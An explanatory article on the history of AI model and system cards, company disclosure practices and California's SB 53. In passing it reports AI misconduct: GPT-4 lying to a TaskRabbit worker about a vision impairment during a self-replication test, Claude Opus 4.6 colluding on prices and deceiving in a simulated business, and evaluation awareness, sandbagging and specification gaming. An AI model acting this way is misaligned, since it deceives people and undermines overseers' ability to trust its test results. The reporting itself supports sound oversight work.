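# From model cards to system cards: how AI companies document their most capable models

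## What is a model card, and how did it become a system card?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a machine-learning model (a program that learns its behaviour from example data), describing the model's purpose, test results and limitations. A system card also covers the filters, usage rules and product around the model, though companies now use the name for almost any long safety report released with a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published such documents with their most capable models, and some are hundreds of pages long.

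The word "card" fitted the original idea better, because *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and they had a specific failure in mind. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not learn this from any documentation they received. The errors came to light only after the models were in use and the people affected complained.

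Other industries had already adopted similar practices. Makers of electronic components ship datasheets that give a part's performance under different test conditions. Car makers adopted crash-test dummies modelled on women's bodies only once studies of actual side-on collisions had shown that women faced a higher risk of serious head injury than men did. Since 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to report trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues wanted machine learning developers to test and report performance in the same way, and proposed a card with nine sections.

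| Part of the card | What the developer writes there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, a contact address |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments that may change performance |
| Metrics | The error measures, the decision thresholds and the treatment of uncertainty |
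| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same for the training data or, failing that, at least how groups are distributed in it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice on use |

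Mitchell and colleagues built an exception into the entry on training data because the data might be proprietary, and they did not want to force companies to reveal their training techniques. For documenting the data, they pointed to a related proposal, "datasheets for datasets", under which the people who assemble a dataset describe its characteristics.

### Why the results come in groups

The quantitative analyses are central to the design. A model can have good overall accuracy and still fail badly for a small group, so the developer reports results separately for, say, women and men, and for older and younger people. These separate results can still miss problems that affect a combination of groups. Mitchell and colleagues retold the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit in 1976 accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned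 that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job. Mitchell and colleagues therefore called for "intersectional" results, which cover combinations such as age with gender.

One of the paper's two example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The researchers trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures labelled for gender and age. The card lists light uses, such as finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles to real images, as well as describing pictures to blind people. It rules out reading emotions, because the people who labelled the pictures judged only how a face looked. The model scores each face, and a threshold of 0.5 separates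 smiling from not smiling. At that threshold, all four reported error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14.

The four error rates are useful together because two groups can match on some of them and differ on others. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of faces labelled as smiling that are not, and the false omission rate is the share of faces labelled as not smiling that are. Suppose a detector wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces as smiling and correctly labels 90% of smiling ones, in each of two groups of 1,000 photos. If 500 people in the first group are smiling, the detector labels 475 faces as smiling and gets 25 of them wrong, about 5%. If only 200 people in the second group are smiling, it labels 220 faces as smiling and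 gets 40 wrong, about 18%, so a "smiling" label is much less reliable in that group.

In the real card, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, so many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might be a poor choice for a diverse audience, and that further training on pictures of older men might even out the error rates. CelebA has no labels for race or skin type, so the researchers could not test the factor behind the failures that had prompted their proposal. They listed this limitation in the section the format provides for caveats.

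The second example is a card for a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google sister company, that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card compares it with the fifth version, which treated such terms more equitably. This comparison supports publishing a new card with every release.

Mitchell and colleagues cautioned that a model card is only as good as the integrity of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing to be used alongside them.

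### From one model to a whole product

A model card describes a single model, but people rarely use one model on its own. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, addressed this problem. A service that ranks posts runs several models, each with its own training data, alongside ordinary software and human reviewers. Some of the models take other models' outputs as their input. Even if every model had an accurate card, a reader still wouldn't know how a post reached the top of the screen.

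The same model can also do different jobs. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, which introduced the idea to the public on 23 February 2022, uses image classifiers as an example. They all predict what is in a picture, but one product may use that prediction to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts.

The system card that Procope and colleagues designed was an interactive page. It opened with a short description of the system and a diagram of its components, and the diagram linked to the model cards for the individual models. The page could also include a step-by-step walkthrough of what the system did with one actual input, which the reader could change to see what happened. Meta's pilot covered Instagram's feed ranking, which orders unseen posts from the accounts a person follows by how likely that person is to be interested in them. Meta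 hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand the card.

Meta acknowledged that a card could be out of date, or wrong for the person reading it, because its systems changed constantly and different users were in different experiments. It also acknowledged that simplifying a technical account could make it false, and that a detailed enough card might help someone attack the system. Procope and colleagues suggested giving different readers different levels of detail, which eases the security problem but means the public sees less.

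### OpenAI's image generator

In April 2022, less than two months after Meta's announcement, OpenAI began a limited preview of DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The accompanying document was titled "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". The name for this kind of document was not yet settled. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) called it a model card, while OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the successor model, links to it as a file named "system-card.md".

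OpenAI's document had a new purpose. While the smile detector's card helps somebody decide whether a model suits a job, OpenAI's document described what could go wrong if people got hold of the model and what the company was doing about it. BigDATAwire (2022) quoted OpenAI's warning that, without enough guardrails, such models could produce a wide range of deceptive content and affect how far people trust what they see. OpenAI also worried that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology.

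Much of OpenAI's response consisted of safeguards outside the model. In February it had invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" the model, which means trying to make it misbehave before release so that the developer can fix the problems they find. Vox reported that one of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first, which OpenAI did. About 400 people had access in the early weeks, including staff, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, and none could use it commercially. By 18 May users had made over 3 million images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and the company was tuning its text filters and preparing to admit up to 1,000 more people a week.

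The document still covered bias, and included the pictures that DALL·E 2 produced for "lawyer" and "flight attendant" as examples of gender and racial bias. Filtering the training data had made one form of bias worse. OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images, partly because sexual content could do disproportionate harm to women, but found that the filtered model generated fewer images of women overall. A group-by-group test would catch this kind of side effect, which a list of safeguards would hide.

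### The GPT-4 card

OpenAI released the *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023, with the language model it was then putting into ChatGPT. A footnote credits the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's announcement and the DALL·E 2 document. The card fills 60 pages of the GPT-4 technical report, about half of them main text and the rest references and appendices.

OpenAI sorted the risks into twelve areas. Some concern what the model writes: false statements that sound convincing ("hallucinations"), harmful content, social bias and disinformation. Others concern how people might use it to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or breach privacy. The rest cover effects on jobs, users trusting the model too much, its interactions with other systems, "risky emergent behaviors" and the risk that the release would speed up a race between developers. OpenAI consulted forecasters about that last risk,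 and they predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI published their prediction but went ahead with the release.

Most of the card's evidence compares how two versions of the model answered the same prompts. "GPT-4-early" had been trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards, and "GPT-4-launch" was the version for release. When asked for websites selling unlicensed guns, the early version supplied some and the launch version refused. But both versions wrote a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race when asked, although the launch version included more caveats. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples, so they show the kinds of failure but not how often each occurs.

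The card reports frequencies by comparing GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content, and it handled sensitive requests, such as medical questions, in line with company policy 29% more often. On a public set of text snippets chosen to provoke toxic language, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are large improvements, but none of the figures is broken down by group of people, and the first two measure compliance with rules OpenAI wrote itself.

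More than 50 outside experts helped with the testing, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that the group included disproportionately many people with higher education and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected which risks they found. Red teamers studying weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, though OpenAI did not say how many questions they used. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, but its answers tended to be vague or wrong when it was asked for instructions with many steps. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to produce a weapon.

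That exercise was an early form of dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In the card's best-known test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop.

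ARC's preliminary experiments suggested that it could not. During the tests, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker did the job. The anecdote spread widely, but ARC had tested only earlier versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released, which had better problem-solving and a longer memory for text. ARC also could not give the model extra training for the task. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both access to the released version and that extra training.

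The other large gap concerns how OpenAI made the model. In the technical report, OpenAI (2023) withheld the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The card explains some of the later safety training, including how a copy of GPT-4 graded refusals against a written rubric. But it omits most of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted under "model details" and "training data", even the minimum they asked for when the data was proprietary.

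### What had changed since the first design

A smile detector has one task, and developers can count its errors by checking its output against labelled photographs. GPT-4 had no single task, and OpenAI described it along with usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. By "system", OpenAI meant one model and the safeguards around it, whereas Meta had meant many models working together in one product. Later cards mostly follow OpenAI's usage.

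The intended reader also changed. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use cards to compare models, and that people harmed by a model might use them to seek a remedy. Meta wrote for Instagram's users. OpenAI wrote that it had focused on safety problems to motivate further work on measuring and reducing them, and it addressed its closing recommendations to other developers and researchers. It also warned in the card that using GPT-4 to help allocate jobs or loans would require careful evaluation across different groups. Under the 2018 proposal, the card itself was supposed to include the results of that evaluation, but now the customer had to produce them.

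Both changes reflect a shift in the kind of harm the cards address. The first model cards were designed for models that, even when used as intended, fail some people more than others. The GPT-4 card devotes much of its space to deliberate misuse and some to a model escaping control, which nobody had yet seen happen. No labelled test set exists for such harms, so developers turned to expert probing and long written arguments, which is one reason the cards kept growing. Bias was still among the twelve areas in 2023, but companies reported less on it in later years.

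## How have the companies' cards changed in length and content?

The GPT-4 card of March 2023 was 60 pages long. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was 232, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Much of the newer material is about models working as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools with little supervision, and about whether the models behave as their developers intended. Anthropic puts most of this material into one long document, while OpenAI and Google have often spread theirs over several.

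### OpenAI

In December 2023 OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does if a model has them. By April 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the framework tracked three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI development itself. In the o3 card, OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level, which would have required extra safeguards, in any of them. OpenAI was now using test results to support a decision under written rules, whereas in the GPT-4 card it had mostly used them to illustrate dangers.

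For some later models, OpenAI wrote only an update to an earlier card. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses the documents into trading cards, lists GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safeguards as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so anyone who wanted the details needed all three documents.

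OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published that April, is a full card again. Like the GPT-4 card, it covers forbidden content and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It also covers whether the model accidentally destroys data, and whether it asks the user to confirm its actions when it operates a computer. These were minor concerns in 2023, when most people used GPT-4 by exchanging text with it. The introduction and the account of data and training both begin on page 4 and the safety results on page 5, so OpenAI still gives very little space to how it makes its models.

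OpenAI now publishes its cards on a website, the Deployment Safety Hub. The card for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, includes a section on alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The section relates the test results to the model's training and discusses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI also reported that Astra's "monitorability", roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. The company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside users give Astra tools. This monitoring uses a significant amount of computing power.

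A shorter companion document, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but it is much better evidence of how often something goes wrong than the cherry-picked pairs of answers in the GPT-4 card.

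### Anthropic

Anthropic called its documents for Claude 2 (July 2023) and Claude 3 (March 2024) model cards. It switched to "system card" in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but still sometimes used the old name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections, one of which changes "model card" to "system card" on page 13. Another correction, added four days later, refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card", although that document's title page reads "System Card".

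A more important change came in May 2025, when Anthropic added an alignment assessment to the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. This assessment looks for deception, hidden goals and similar behaviour. Anthropic also added a model welfare assessment, which examines the model's apparent preferences and signs of distress in case these matter morally.

Both now take up a large share of the card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which runs to about 145 pages, the alignment assessment takes up 31 pages and the welfare assessment 17. Another 30 report scores in coding, mathematics, law, medicine and other fields. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test for social stereotypes, takes up about two pages. Mitchell and colleagues had put results for different groups of people at the centre of a model card. The nearest equivalent here may be the few pages that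 compare performance across languages.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the major cards at length, welcomed Anthropic's inclusion of the scores, arguing in *Claude Opus 4.5* that what a model can do bears directly on how safe it is. The next card contained an example. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), an outside summary, reports that the model earned $8,017 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, against a previous best of $5,478. The summary also says that the model's greater tendency to win at any cost led to price collusion, deception and false claims, which the earnings alone would not show.

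Anthropic issued at least eight cards between mid-April and early November 2026, three of which covered two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, is a good example of what they contain. The table lists its main safety sections and some of the findings. The alignment findings come from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

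| Part of the Opus 5.5 card | Some of what Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's safety framework) | Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but not as a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development due to AI. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. |
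| Cyberattacks | The model matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, on every reported test. Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | The model gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests than Claude Opus 5 did, mainly on illegal drugs. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. |
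| Agentic safety | Without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. |
| Alignment | The model had the best results so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. New tests used longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. |

Some of these results are unflattering, and Anthropic put them in the summary at the front. It had done the same three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. There it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

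The Opus 5.5 card also includes a summary by an outside evaluator, the non-profit organisation METR (2026), of its own work. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

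### Google DeepMind

Google attached a model card to its first Gemini technical report in December 2023. By 2025 it was publishing short, separate cards. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google described the cards as a source of "essential information" and promised a detailed technical report once per model family. The August *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens those reports to academic papers on a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark results.

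Google then moved much of the material on severe risks into separate reports. One of these, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), is named after the company's safety framework, which dates from May 2024. By November 2025 the framework covered four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Mowshowitz complained that Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro and often left out the results.

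Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is a much fuller document. It covers manipulation in about 15 pages, weapons in 12 and cyberattacks in 7, with a section on outside testing for each. Loss of control, the risk that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, has become a major subject, with 27 pages before the separate alignment assessment begins on page 90. Google also sets out the key assumptions behind its conclusions. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

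In the alignment assessment, Google examines cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose. The weapons chapter has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, because a model that held back in a test would look less dangerous than it is.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's cards for Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) stayed closer to the 2018 design. Outside developers, who could download these models and build on them, were much like the readers Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The cards gave intended and out-of-scope uses, the amount of training data, the computing time and the estimated carbon emissions. OpenAI had withheld much of the equivalent information for GPT-4. Free Systems' collection includes three of Meta's newer models, called Muse, all from August and September 2026.

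xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) rated that model's overall risk of malicious use and loss of control as low, but Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, considered Grok 4.6, released a year later, the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

### How long are the documents?

| Document | Date | Length | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 card | March 2023 | 60 pages | The document |
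| Claude Opus 4.5 card | November 2025 | 150 pages | Mowshowitz |
| Claude Opus 4.6 card | February 2026 | 212 pages | *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 card | April 2026 | 232 pages | AllThings.How |
| Claude Sonnet 5 card | June 2026 | About 145 pages | The document's contents list |
| GPT-6 Astra card | September 2026 | About 28,000 words | Free Systems |
| Gemini 4 Argon report | October 2026 | More than 90 pages | The document's contents list |

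Word counts allow a fairer comparison than page counts, which depend on layout and the number of charts. In September 2026 Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The model cards must be much shorter, because 22 documents of that length would total about 675,000 words.

Anthropic's reports were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, was about 28,000 words, shorter than the average system card.

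### Why is length a poor measure of disclosure?

Much of a long card may be reused text. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz skipped the card's introduction because it had not changed, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) found no meaningful differences in the section on training. Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 use the same sentence to describe the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. OpenAI's paragraph on monitoring Astra appears word for word in both the card and the shorter overview, so adding the lengths of the two documents would count it twice.

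A card's length also depends on what the company puts in the same file. The Sonnet 5 card includes 30 pages of capability scores and would be about 115 pages long without them. Anthropic could have published those scores elsewhere without disclosing any less. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others devote much more space to safety tests or the decision to release the model. Two companies that report the same benchmark may also have used different settings.

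A card may be shorter because the company did less testing, sometimes for a sensible reason. Sonnet 5 was less capable than models Anthropic had already assessed, so Anthropic ran only automated tests for biological weapons and held no trials with human participants. It did hold such trials for Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model. Mowshowitz reports that 13 of the 16 participants in one biology exercise said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed that conclusion, which the card did not state.

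Long documents can have the same omissions as short ones. Mowshowitz noted that the 150-page Opus 4.5 card and Google's brief account of Gemini 3 Pro both mentioned tests whose results the companies withheld. A short correction can also change how a reader should understand a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test set. The reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not used in training.

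A card can change after release. Within days of launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed one of the model's safeguards, which detects requests for help with building competing language models, so that an older Claude model handles those requests. Anthropic rewrote the matching passages of the card and listed the edits at the front. The list lets readers see why copies downloaded at different times describe the safeguard differently.

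### Several documents for one model

Some information about a model is often in a separate document. Since 2026 Anthropic has published Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from all its models and safeguards together, while a system card covers a new model and how it changes that assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic rates this risk as low and refers readers to that report for the full argument.

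There are good reasons to keep the Risk Report separate from the system cards. Part of the risk comes from how Anthropic's own staff use its models, and repeating the analysis of that use in every card would make the cards even longer. The Risk Report also discusses unreleased models, which have not had a release that would prompt a card. Google's plan to publish one technical report per model family similarly avoids repetition.

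Readers have to find all the documents and work out which claims still apply. Counting the pages of a single file can also make a company look more or less open than it is. A fair comparison of Gemini 3 Pro's documentation with Anthropic's would have to include at least the Gemini model card and safety-framework report.

The documents may also come out at different times. Under the policy in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google would publish the detailed technical report only once the series was generally available, although people were already using the preview.

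## Which cards came late, thin or not at all, and what followed?

Google held back the detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led to a public dispute over whether it had broken its promises about publishing safety information. Google and its competitors had made such promises to several governments, and much of the dispute was about what the promises covered.

### What had the companies promised?

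At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The pledge defined that scope as models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter. Each report was to cover safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it was responsible to disclose them), significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

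*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), an article for Fortune, discusses two later international promises alongside the White House text. In October 2023 Google accepted a voluntary G7 code that called for public reports on what advanced systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for. In Seoul in May 2024 it joined other companies in promising to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, took part in assessing risks. The companies could withhold details from the public if releasing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they would still share those details with their home governments.

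The White House pledge is quite specific about which models need a report and what belongs in it, but it sets no deadline.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, while advertising it as the company's most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

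In the week of Gemini's release, Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini was better than those models, as Google's benchmark scores suggested, outsiders had good reason to ask whether it carried the same risk, but they could not find out from anything Google had published.

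Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". It lacked important results, such as those from red teaming to see whether the model could help with biological weapons. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston saw two possible explanations. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users.

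Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said that the fuller report would follow once the preview ended.

Calling the model a preview is a weak answer, because a model can cause harm during a preview as easily as after one if enough people can use it. The White House pledge covers "public releases", and people could already use the model through Google's AI Studio, with some limits. Google was also making it widely available to American college students. OpenAI had described the risks of DALL·E 2 at the start of its preview, although far fewer people could use that model.

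Google has a better defence in that the pledge set no deadline. It could argue that a report published three months after release still met the letter of the pledge. But by then the report is of little use to anyone who had to decide in March whether to rely on the model. If Google had finished its safety tests before the release, as it said, it could have published at least a summary of the results on the day of release.

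The lawmakers' letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, addressed this weakness in the wording. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gains access to a model. They also asked for a set timetable for safety reports and for the names of the government agencies and other outsiders who had tested each model, with the dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, the company had not answered Fortune's questions about government testing.

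Bankston raised another problem with Google's plan to publish one full report per model family. Developers often train a model further for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, and the resulting version can behave very differently from the original. If the only report describes the original, readers may not learn about the difference.

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any. According to the group's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first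 said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card.

Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced new model that week. This is plausible but unproven, because extra reasoning time can also raise a score. Either way, Google had not published the further tests that it said confirmed the update was safe.

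### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same month with a card, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

OpenAI was probably right under the White House wording, because the pledge applies only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. OpenAI cited that passage when CyberScoop asked about its policy. The record score of 72.0% that OpenAI advertised on one test of understanding long videos does not put the model ahead overall.

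Critics objected to the exemption. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI, a company that sells red teaming, noted that OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses. Many of those businesses would therefore switch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether companies need to test such versions, but complained that OpenAI had backed away from an earlier commitment without clearly saying so.

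SplxAI ran its own comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using a chatbot set up as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and more than 1,000 simulated cases. With instructions written for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The results improved after the team spent four to five hours writing new instructions along the lines OpenAI recommended. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of reusing old instructions than of how safe GPT-4.1 can be when used carefully. A business about to switch models would still want to know about that danger, and a card could have described it.

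On 14 May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for several of its models. *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (Abdullahi, 2025) lists the scores, where 1 is best. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to harmful requests and 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people. On StrongReject, a set of jailbreaks from academic research, it scored 0.23, below o3 and GPT-4o mini.

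Since o3 had not reached OpenAI's "High" level in any tracked ability, the weaker GPT-4.1 probably had not either, which makes its missing report less alarming with regard to catastrophic harm. But a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak than a stronger one, and GPT-4.1 was. It is reasonable to skip some dangerous-capability tests because a model is "not a frontier model", but that is a poor reason to say nothing about its safeguards.

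The Hub was an improvement because OpenAI can update it after launch, while most cards describe a model at release, but it did not replace a card. It contained what OpenAI called a "subset" of its evaluations, and Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* points out that the company runs the tests and chooses which results to share.

### Llama 4 and Deep Research

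Meta's card for Llama 4, also from April 2025, was about as short as Google's six-page card and drew similar criticism. Earlier that year, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's card. OpenAI gave the newsletter Transformer some information about its safety testing when asked.

Bankston concluded that if companies kept failing to honour promises they had made voluntarily, lawmakers would have to write clear requirements and enforce them.

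### What does California's SB 53 require?

California did so within months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The law places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, which Fortune (2026) describes as those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The table draws on summaries by two other law firms, ZwillGen and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

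| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | When, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | To the public, on releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summary and results of catastrophic-risk assessments, any use of outside evaluators, and steps taken under the safety framework | Large frontier developers | To the public, in the same report |
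| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | To the public, on the company's website |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | To a state agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

A model or system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report. Developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

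These rules would have made both 2025 disputes harder for the companies to win. Google would have had to publish a report when it released the model, unless it could show that a public preview was not a release. It would also have had to say whether outsiders had assessed the catastrophic risks. OpenAI could not have relied on o3 being stronger, because the duty covers new and modified frontier models whether or not they outperform other models.

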